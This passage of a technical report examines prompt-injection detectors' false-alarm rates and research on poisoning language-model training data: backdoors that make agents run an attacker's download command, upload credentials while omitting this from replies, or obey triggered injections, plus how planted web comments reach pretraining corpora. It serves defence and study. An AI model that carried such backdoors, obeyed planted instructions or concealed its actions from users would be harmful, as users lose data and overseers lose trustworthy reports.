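About one alarm in 145 is real. Checking the day's alarms at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours.

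At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flagged two of AgentDojo's 339 harmless responses and none of τ-bench's 1,533. Even if the τ-bench responses were a random sample of the company's traffic, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.2%, or 200 false alarms a day. A company has to test tens of thousands of its own harmless responses to tell a good false-positive rate from an excellent one.

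False alarms cost more in an agent than in a chat, because one task usually involves several API responses and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. If a detector flags a share f of harmless responses, a task has n of them and the errors are independent, then

share of tasks blocked = 1 − (1 − f)^n

AgentDojo's 339 responses come from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. With ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate of 30.1%, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 ≈ 0.71, so about 71% of tasks should be blocked. Liu found that 69.1% were.

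The formula overestimates the share of tasks blocked when false alarms cluster in the same tasks or when tasks vary a lot in length. On τ-bench, with about 2.3 responses per task and a false-positive rate of 66.9%, it predicts that 92% of tasks will be blocked, but ProtectAI v2 blocked 80.3%. The formula is still useful for estimating how the chance of a block rises as agents take on longer tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with 3.5 responses has about a 3% chance of being blocked, and one with 20 responses has an 18% chance.

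### Carrying a threshold from chat to documents

An operator might choose a detector's threshold by testing it on typed prompts, then use the same threshold for documents. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the effect on ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless typed prompts and left it unchanged.

The documents came from BIPIA. In 150 of them, the planted instruction changed the form of the model's answer, for example by having it translate the text or replace words with emoji. The table compares these with 396 typed jailbreaks.

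| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Typed jailbreaks missed | Planted instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 13.6% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 14.5% | 1.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% |

All three classifiers did much worse on planted instructions than on jailbreaks, and each flagged more than 1% of harmless documents. They also missed between 53% and 84% of attacks in the collection of typed injections that Biswas used to set the thresholds.

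The missed attacks received very low scores, averaging between 0.001 and 0.007. Biswas argues that operators cannot solve the problem by sending doubtful cases to a person, because the missed attacks do not look doubtful. The low thresholds, between 0.004 and 0.028, weaken this argument because any attack the detector missed had to score below them. Biswas acknowledges this but points out that the average scores were still well below the thresholds.

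A separate experiment by Biswas helps to explain the misses. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own, but only 0.070 inside documents. The drop came from the coherence of the surrounding text rather than its length, since the instructions scored 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around them and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. The text of an ordinary email can therefore hide an instruction from this classifier. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero with or without a document, which is consistent with its narrower purpose.

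A new threshold would not fix ProtectAI v2. When Biswas chose one using the harmless documents themselves, again allowing 1% false positives, the classifier missed more than 98% of the planted instructions, because harmless and injected documents had similar scores. A lower threshold would, however, let a Qwen2.5-7B judge catch many more injected documents. At the threshold chosen on typed prompts, the judge missed 80.5% of the planted instructions that changed the form of the answer, but its AUROC on the same documents was 0.909, which means it usually ranked injected documents above harmless ones.

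Biswas also tested whether the injections worked on two small Qwen models with no other defence, which followed 41% and 43% of them. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed between 53% and 68% of the successful injections. The attacks the detectors caught were no more likely to have worked than the ones they missed. All of these results come from one source of documents, and half of the injected inputs were 19 tokens or shorter, so longer emails could give different results.

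### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how much over-defence a classifier can show despite scoring well on an ordinary test. They trained three classifiers, and the best had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1. F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real. This classifier's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.2%.

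They then gave it 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned security, system prompts, instructions or similar subjects, and it flagged 31.4% of them. A simpler classifier, which works from single words and pairs of words, gave a score of 0.850 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

Raising the threshold did not solve this. At the setting that produced the fewest false positives while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more, the best classifier still wrongly flagged an average of 22.6% of these prompts. When the researchers added 600 harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks, about a third of the whole set scored above 0.9. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also miss many attacks.

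More training data helped only with text of the same kind. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples full of security language and retrained the classifier. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own, similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Liu found that the detection of attacks depended on form in the same way.

The format of API responses can make over-defence worse. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless prompts from their set and wrapped each in JSON, a common data-exchange format. The best classifier flagged 71.9% of the wrapped prompts, compared with 38.3% of the full set without wrapping. These stress tests use difficult examples, so they do not predict false-positive rates for an ordinary shop. They are more relevant to a software company whose customers ask about system prompts, or to an agent that reads security articles.

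Shire and Kim also calculated that 89.3% of the best classifier's alarms are real when one input in ten is an injection, but only 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

### Adapting a detector to each channel

An operator can easily reduce false alarms by changing what the detector reads. AgentDojo's responses contain field names such as "message" beside the values. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate at the default threshold stayed at about 74%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections.

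Sheltron lets the application tag text with its recorded source. Changing the tag from "other" to the one for a tool result cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Also giving it the user's request raised the rate to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe including the request, so the classifier may never have seen such input in training.

Liu's method of replaying function calls is also practical for a company because it needs only a set of ordinary tasks and the responses they produce, with no attacks or language model. The company can count how many of these harmless responses each detector flags and how many tasks those flags would block. It should test chat messages separately and set a different threshold for them, because neither the false alarms nor the scores from API responses carry over to chat messages. Meta also recommends training Prompt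 Guard on examples from the application.

Attackers who adapt to the detector will lower all of these detection rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Schulhoff and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker, so a company can rely on its own measurements of them.

Liu recommends using a detector as a filter in front of other defences, such as checks on the agent's actions, not as a replacement for them. Horizon-Labs, the best of the 15 detectors on agent responses, missed 17.8% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, even though these were well-known attacks from a public benchmark.

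## Instructions planted in training data

An assistant can act on instructions that an attacker planted in its training data, even if the attacker's words don't appear in the user's chat, emails or any API response. A detector may therefore have none of the attacker's text to score.

### From a document to a change in weights

In pretraining, the training software measures how badly the model predicts each token of a document. For tokens x_1 to x_n, it adds up the errors as a loss:

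L(θ) = −Σ_t log P_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_t−1)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. The software then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how the loss responds to each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

When a model trains on one of the fake mail-assistant logs, it assigns a low probability to the forwarding call that follows the odd phrase. The loss there is therefore large, and the update makes the call slightly more probable. One document has almost no effect, but if enough documents repeat the pattern in varied settings, the model may produce the call after the phrase even in settings that none of them described. The training makes small changes across billions of weights, so nobody can read the planted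 instruction there as text. Fine-tuning in post-training changes the weights in the same way.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, described the outcome as a prompt that isn't there. If x is the user's message and p is the attacker's instruction, the poisoned model M behaves like this:

M(x) = the answer to x and p together, if x fits the attacker's chosen situation

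M(x) = the answer to x alone, otherwise

The "virtual prompt" p never appears in the input, so it can affect ordinary users who ask ordinary questions.

### Slanted answers, backdoors and weaker resistance

Planted text can slant or falsify what a model writes about a subject, or it can install a backdoor. It can also make the model more likely to follow later injections, in which case there may be no false statement or fixed trigger to look for.

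Yan and colleagues measured how far poisoned training data could slant a model's answers. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small early assistant model, on 52,000 examples, some of which they had replaced with questions about a topic paired with negative answers. None of the poisoned examples stated the attacker's instruction. With 52 of them, the share of negative answers to new questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520, it reached 44.5%, and negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%. Negative answers about abortion rose less, from 10% to 32%. Scores on general instructions hardly changed.

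With the same instruction written openly in its prompt, the unpoisoned model gave negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time. Alpaca was poor at following such an explicit instruction, but it could learn the resulting behaviour from examples. The researchers also found that people would have difficulty spotting the bias without checking other sources, because each answer sounded convincing.

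In this experiment the topic was the trigger, so the attacker didn't need to deliver anything after training. Most research on poisoning uses an artificial trigger, which makes it easier to measure how much planted text an attack needs.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Researchers used to express the amount of planted text an attacker needs as a share of the training data. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, even 0.1% is billions of tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share or only a fixed number of documents.

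The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

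The poisoned documents were meant to teach a model a simple behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and took an increase of 50 as enough to show a successful attack.

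The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they give the model little evidence against what it has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. In a separate experiment, they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. However, the backdoor slowly faded when training continued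 on clean text alone.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a different behaviour. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and used only "Sure" as the answer, so the training answers contained nothing harmful. After training, some Llama models answered new harmful requests with "Sure" followed by the forbidden material, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly wrote "Sure" and stopped.

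Planting instructions gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to put documents while the number needed stays about the same. But writing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal are simple changes, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent's harmful actions, would need more data. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training.

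### A command planted before the agent exists

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, and doesn't know the model's design, its chat format or how the developer will turn it into an agent. The attacker wants the agent to respond to the trigger by writing a shell command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, so one planted association can serve many purposes.

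The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. (How such documents could pass a developer's crawling and filtering is a separate problem.) They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. They first fine-tuned it on more than 140,000 examples of terminal tasks, general questions and safe answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving terminal tasks correctly.

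The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. "Demonstrations" were fake chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Because an attacker can't know which chat format the agent will use, the researchers wrote these chats in 32 public formats and left out the agent's own. "Declarations" stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that a certain path now triggers the command. Another model wrote the documents on thousands of computing topics, in styles such as changelogs, manuals and forum answers.

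They also compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the folder name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a machine at Anthropic.

For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the researchers ran the agent 32 times. The table shows the results for declarations at the end of post-training, averaged over three seeds:

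| Model | Path trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Path trigger: per try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 tries because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rare-string backdoor also worked unevenly. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts, in some of the seeds, or both.

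The researchers searched the agent's output for the command but did not run it. A second model reviewed a sample of the commands and judged that 98.5% of those produced with the path trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have worked as written.

Several controls link the behaviour to the poison. Models trained on clean text never wrote the command. Poisoned models never wrote it on a standard set of terminal tasks, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries when the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the backdoor. The path trigger worked equally well on new paths and on those in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern.

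The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably exaggerates the path trigger's advantage over the rare string. The researchers tested the path trigger on requests to set up a system. Their example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. They tested the rare string on unrelated jobs, such as checking when files had changed, and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The controls without a trigger covered those unrelated jobs but not the setup requests. The attacker's address in the command must still come from the poisoned data, but the different requests may explain much of the difference in success.

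Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion model, demonstrations produced the command on 3.2% of prompts with the path trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that a declaration teaches the model a belief, which it can apply in any format, while a demonstration teaches a way of responding that later chat training can overwrite. That is plausible, but the declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety may account for part of the difference. Whatever the cause, the result makes defense harder, because a filter could look for fake chats much more easily than for a false sentence in a technical note.

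### How many documents does an action take?

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, with declarations throughout. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries with the rare string. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller models had smaller corpora:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
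|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | no run | no run | 20.0% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, cutting the poisoned share of the corpus from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, reduced the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. With the path trigger, 250 poisoned documents had no effect on any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 had none on the two smaller models.

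Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with 250 documents, but Hu and colleagues had no successes in five runs with that number. Part of the difference is length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' about 200, so 250 of the longer documents contain roughly as many tokens as 2,500 of the shorter ones. Even with similar token counts, the poison reliably compromised models in Souly and colleagues' study but affected 1.4% of prompts in Hu and colleagues'. Souly and colleagues also looked for gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues looked for a command after three further stages of clean training.

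None of this contradicts the constant-number finding, which is about how the required number of documents changes with corpus size. That number can be small for gibberish and large for an action. Testing the finding for actions means holding the number of documents fixed and varying the amount of clean text, as the 50,000 row does. Its results of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% follow no clear pattern and may be mostly noise, since three runs of the 4-billion model at the full dose, differing only in random seed, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. It is still unknown whether a near-constant number is enough to plant an action in pretraining.

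The evidence for fine-tuning is better. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload a user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

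No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half the data, while runs with about 1,000 or more often did. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poison. These results give limited support to the constant-number finding for an action, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The threshold was also well above the 50 to 90 examples that were enough for simple changes.

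Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with the same data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would have noticed nothing. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials on ordinary dates, which would make them easier to catch.

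BadAgent, a 2024 attack on agents that browse, shop and operate computers, used no more than 500 malicious examples and succeeded more than 85% of the time, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that BadAgent's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. That is easy for someone who controls a small training set, but it doesn't show whether a few malicious pages in a web-sized corpus would have the same effect.

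### Surviving post-training

In Hu and colleagues' main runs, post-training did not erase what the attacker had planted. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

Before post-training, the average for the path trigger was only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% between seeds. The base model had not yet learned the chat format, so it could not reliably express what it had learned about the trigger. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which made the backdoor more effective. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore conclude that it is safe and then make the backdoor usable by training the model into an agent.

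Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with their German backdoor. Simulated safety training on 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and about 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The content of the later training may explain the difference. Their examples trained the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the false rule about file paths. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples against it, although general safety training may oppose behaviour that is obviously harmful.

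Developers can try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent to stand in for an attacker's. They then added a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to stop responding to it. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted action. Training away the known backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors, including some with very different triggers. The method was less reliable when the attacker had installed several backdoors together. Since all the backdoors came from fine-tuning, the results may not carry over to rules that a model has absorbed from half a million documents.

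### Who supplies the trigger

Detecting a backdoor in use depends on how its trigger gets into the context. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Yang and colleagues sorted agent backdoors in 2024 by whether the trigger is in the user's request, in an observation such as a web page or tool output, or in the agent's own reasoning. In BadAgent, a trigger in the agent's surroundings could make the agent click on a malicious part of a page or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes triggers that users can't see, such as invisible elements in a page's code.

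Some triggers need no delivery from the attacker at all:

| Trigger | What puts it in the context |
|---|---|
| A rare string | The attacker, through a message, an email or a web page |
| A file path with a company's name in it | The user's request or the company's own computers |
| A topic, such as a politician | Anyone who asks about it |
| A combination of technical words | Users in the profession that the attacker has chosen |
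| A date | The application, which tells the model what day it is |

A detector could find a rare string if it looks for unusual characters as well as instructions. The other triggers, such as file paths, are harmless text that nobody wrote for the attack. An operator could not remove every file path from an engineer's requests without making the agent useless.

The date trigger in *SilentCall* also shows how little of an attack a user may see. On at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, the agent made the upload alongside the call the user had asked for, and in the main test its replies never mentioned the upload. The researchers had built each poisoned example by inserting the upload into a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged, so the model learned to leave the upload out of its replies without being rewarded for silence. When they gave the original model the same upload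 and its result in the context, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The malicious call was still visible to software that checks an agent's actions before they run.

*SilentCall* and the work of Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a model and publishes it for others to download. This attacker controls what proportion of the training data is poisoned and can test the model before release. Someone who only publishes web pages can do neither, so the near-perfect success rates are not estimates of how well poisoning would work in pretraining.

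### A trained-in trigger inside an API response

An attacker can combine channels by planting a trigger in training data and sending it later in an email or on a web page. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, used this combination against StruQ and SecAlign, the training methods that teach a model to ignore instructions in its data. (The first author of those methods is a different Chen.)

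The attacker in the experiment contributes 2% of a developer's 100,000 fine-tuning examples. Each poisoned example contains an ordinary request, a second ordinary request with the trigger on both sides, and then the first request again. The training answer responds only to the request between the triggers. None of the requests is harmful, so a filter for dangerous content has nothing to flag. Repeating the first request also makes the example read more naturally, which defeats filters for improbable text.

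The developer then applies StruQ or SecAlign, using clean data. Later, the attacker puts the trigger on both sides of a malicious instruction in a web page. In one test, the instruction told the model to output the address of a phishing site. The table compares this attack with the most successful of five ordinary injections, using 500 samples:

| Model | StruQ: best ordinary attack | StruQ: with backdoor | SecAlign: best ordinary attack | SecAlign: with backdoor |
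|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

SecAlign stopped nearly all ordinary injections but almost none of the backdoored ones. Its training examples never included the trigger, so the exception the attacker had planted remained. SecAlign partly succeeded in a test with advertisements on Mistral, where it limited the attack's success rate to 50%.

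The planted examples contained only everyday requests, but the backdoor also made the models follow phishing instructions and, in most attempts, reveal a password that the system prompt told them to protect. The attacker can therefore choose the instruction after training. For Carlos's assistant, the same trigger could mark an order to forward mail one month and an order to delete it the next.

The amount of poisoned data mattered here too. The attack was about as strong with 0.5% of the data poisoned as with 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% of the time with StruQ. Defences of this kind may therefore still help against an attacker who can poison only a little of the training data. All three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

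An operator who screens API responses has some chance of catching this attack, because the web page contains a visible instruction as well as the trigger. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, designed a version without a visible instruction. Their attacker publishes a model fine-tuned for a particular field, such as an assistant for people who stream video. When a user's question contains certain technical words, the agent retrieves its stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request.

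The server replies with text relevant to the question. To find out where the user lives, it sends a statement that network performance varies with the internet provider and the region, and the agent then asks the user for both. This statement isn't a command, so a classifier that looks for commands in API responses would not flag it. The reply can also contain the trigger words. If the agent repeats them in its answer, they stay in the conversation and reactivate the backdoor on the next turn, even if the user's next message contains none of them.

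### Training a model to obey injections

Poisoning can also help injections that contain no agreed trigger. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu et al., 2024) describes an attack on the stage at which developers train a model to prefer some answers over others. The attacker joins two unrelated requests with text typical of injections, such as a claim that the first task is complete, and marks the answer to the second request as the better one. A model trained on these examples learns to switch to the second request, which is the opposite of the instruction hierarchy's aim of keeping it on the original task.

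The researchers added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained four small models. They then tested injections across 49 pairs of tasks. Their stricter measure counted an attack as successful only if the model completed the injected task and dropped the original one. The average score for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.39 after clean training to 0.66 after poisoned training, and for Gemma-7B from 0.22 to 0.54. The scores for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B rose by 0.12 and 0.11. Results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

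Injections worded differently from the planted examples also became more successful, apparently because the models had learned to follow the most recent instruction. Any later attacker could exploit this. Searching for a trigger would help little, but a developer could compare the model's resistance to injection before and after each stage of training. These models were already easy to inject after clean training, so the experiment can't show how much the same poison would weaken a current model that resists nearly all ordinary attacks. Poison also made up about a tenth of the data, probably far more than an outsider could contribute to a large developer's training set.

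An attacker might add to a model's training data through the chat window. Many chatbots ask users to rate an answer or choose between two. Shao and colleagues describe a user who types an injection, picks the answer that obeys it, and repeats this many times. If the developer trains on those ratings without checking them, messages that did no harm in the chat become training examples for the next model.

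API responses can enter training data in a similar way. Developers often record agents at work and use the recordings for fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes attackers who poison the environment where an agent collects this data, so that its recorded actions include the behaviour they want. A company that trains its next mail assistant on sessions like Carlos's would need to remove any in which the assistant obeyed a hostile email. If the assistant's final reply didn't mention what it had done, the company would have to check the function calls to find those sessions.

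## Finding planted text and trained-in backdoors

Before training, a developer can scan the corpus for planted instructions, which are still readable text. After training, only their effect on the weights remains, so the developer has to look for that effect in the model's behaviour or activations.

### From a web page to a training corpus

A planted page has to get through several steps before a model trains on it. A crawler saves a copy of the page. Software extracts the main text, deletes duplicates and discards documents that look like spam or score badly on a quality test. The developer then decides how much of each source to use, and may train on only a sample of what remains. The attacker controls none of these steps, and most early research on poisoning assumed that the poisoned text would reach the training data.

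Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues checked that assumption for ten image datasets and for Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The maintainers had published the image datasets as lists of web addresses, so each user had to download the pictures again. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them and serve different pictures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The researchers bought a few of the domains, served no pictures from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

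Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not the live site. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit just before an article is copied. Volunteers may revert the edit soon after, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Their estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on the number of edits.

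The researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the expired domains. The defences were fairly simple. Six of the ten datasets began to include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day before release, giving editors time to revert about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Neither defence suits Common Crawl, which supplies many text corpora, because it has no trusted originals to compare pages with and no editors to revert bad changes.

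### Comment sections as an entry point

An attacker can also get text into Common Crawl by commenting on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

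Researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They replaced the real comments in saved copies with short question-and-answer pairs, then ran the copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
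| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference, probably because each comment was on a page that was otherwise unique. The filters evaluate whole pages, so the planted comments had little effect on whether a page passed. The pass rate was 5.5% for pages with planted comments and 7.2% for pages with their original ones. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival.

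If an attacker could comment on every page that has a comment section, the affected documents would outnumber Wikipedia's, which make up only 0.067% of Dolma 3. A smaller campaign might be enough, since Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get that many through, but a program can skip pages without comments. About 4% of comments planted on the remaining pages survive, so roughly 6,300 would be enough.

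The estimate is weaker on whether an attacker can post the comments at all. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted only on their own test sites, so their figures don't account for spam filters or moderators. The figures also don't account for any sampling by the developer.

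Advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, did not work because browsers load most of them separately from the page. The researchers found no advertising text in more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl.

### What a corpus filter can look for

Filters find odd text most easily, such as a row of rare punctuation marks, a block of random characters, or a chat log with role tags in the middle of a travel blog. Duplicate detection can catch a paragraph that an attacker posts on a thousand sites. Filters can also use a document's source, giving less weight to pages where strangers can post.

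Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which removes odd strings as a side effect. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. Blocks of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and an artificial trigger word in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

The plain-prose "declarations" that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command in an agent give these filters very little to detect. They contain no role tags, and the everyday trigger is just a file path. However, every document contains the same web address in a command to download and run a script, so a developer could search for addresses that appear in such commands across many unrelated sites. Many legitimate programs are installed with similar commands, so people would have to check the results. Hu and colleagues added their documents to a corpus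 that was already filtered, so the experiment can't show how many would have got through the filters.

Specialised vocabulary can hide a trigger too. *SCOUT* (2025) describes attacks that used ordinary healthcare terms as triggers in medical language models and got past defences that look for unnatural language.

Discarding the training examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicts worst, can fail to remove poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this filter on Llama-7B with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of which trained the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would have. The model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned answers did not produce unusually high loss.

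In an extreme case, poisoned text may not mention its subject at all. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to general questions. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% on Gemma-4-12B to 96% on Qwen3-14B. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. These included using a judge model that knew the method and the target, and paraphrasing every answer.

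This result is a warning to anyone who fine-tunes on a stranger's dataset, but it is weaker evidence of a risk from web pages. In the main tests, every example came from the biased model, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, so a few hundred such documents in a web-sized corpus would probably have no effect.

When the text gives no clue, the developer can still use provenance, the record of where and when each document was collected. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before extraction or filtering them separately, and comparing copies of a page over time to flag newly added text. Stripping comments would keep out all text planted in them, but would also lose useful discussion. Good records also help after an attack. A developer who finds one poisoned page can look up other documents from the same source and see which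 models trained on them.

### How much a filter has to catch

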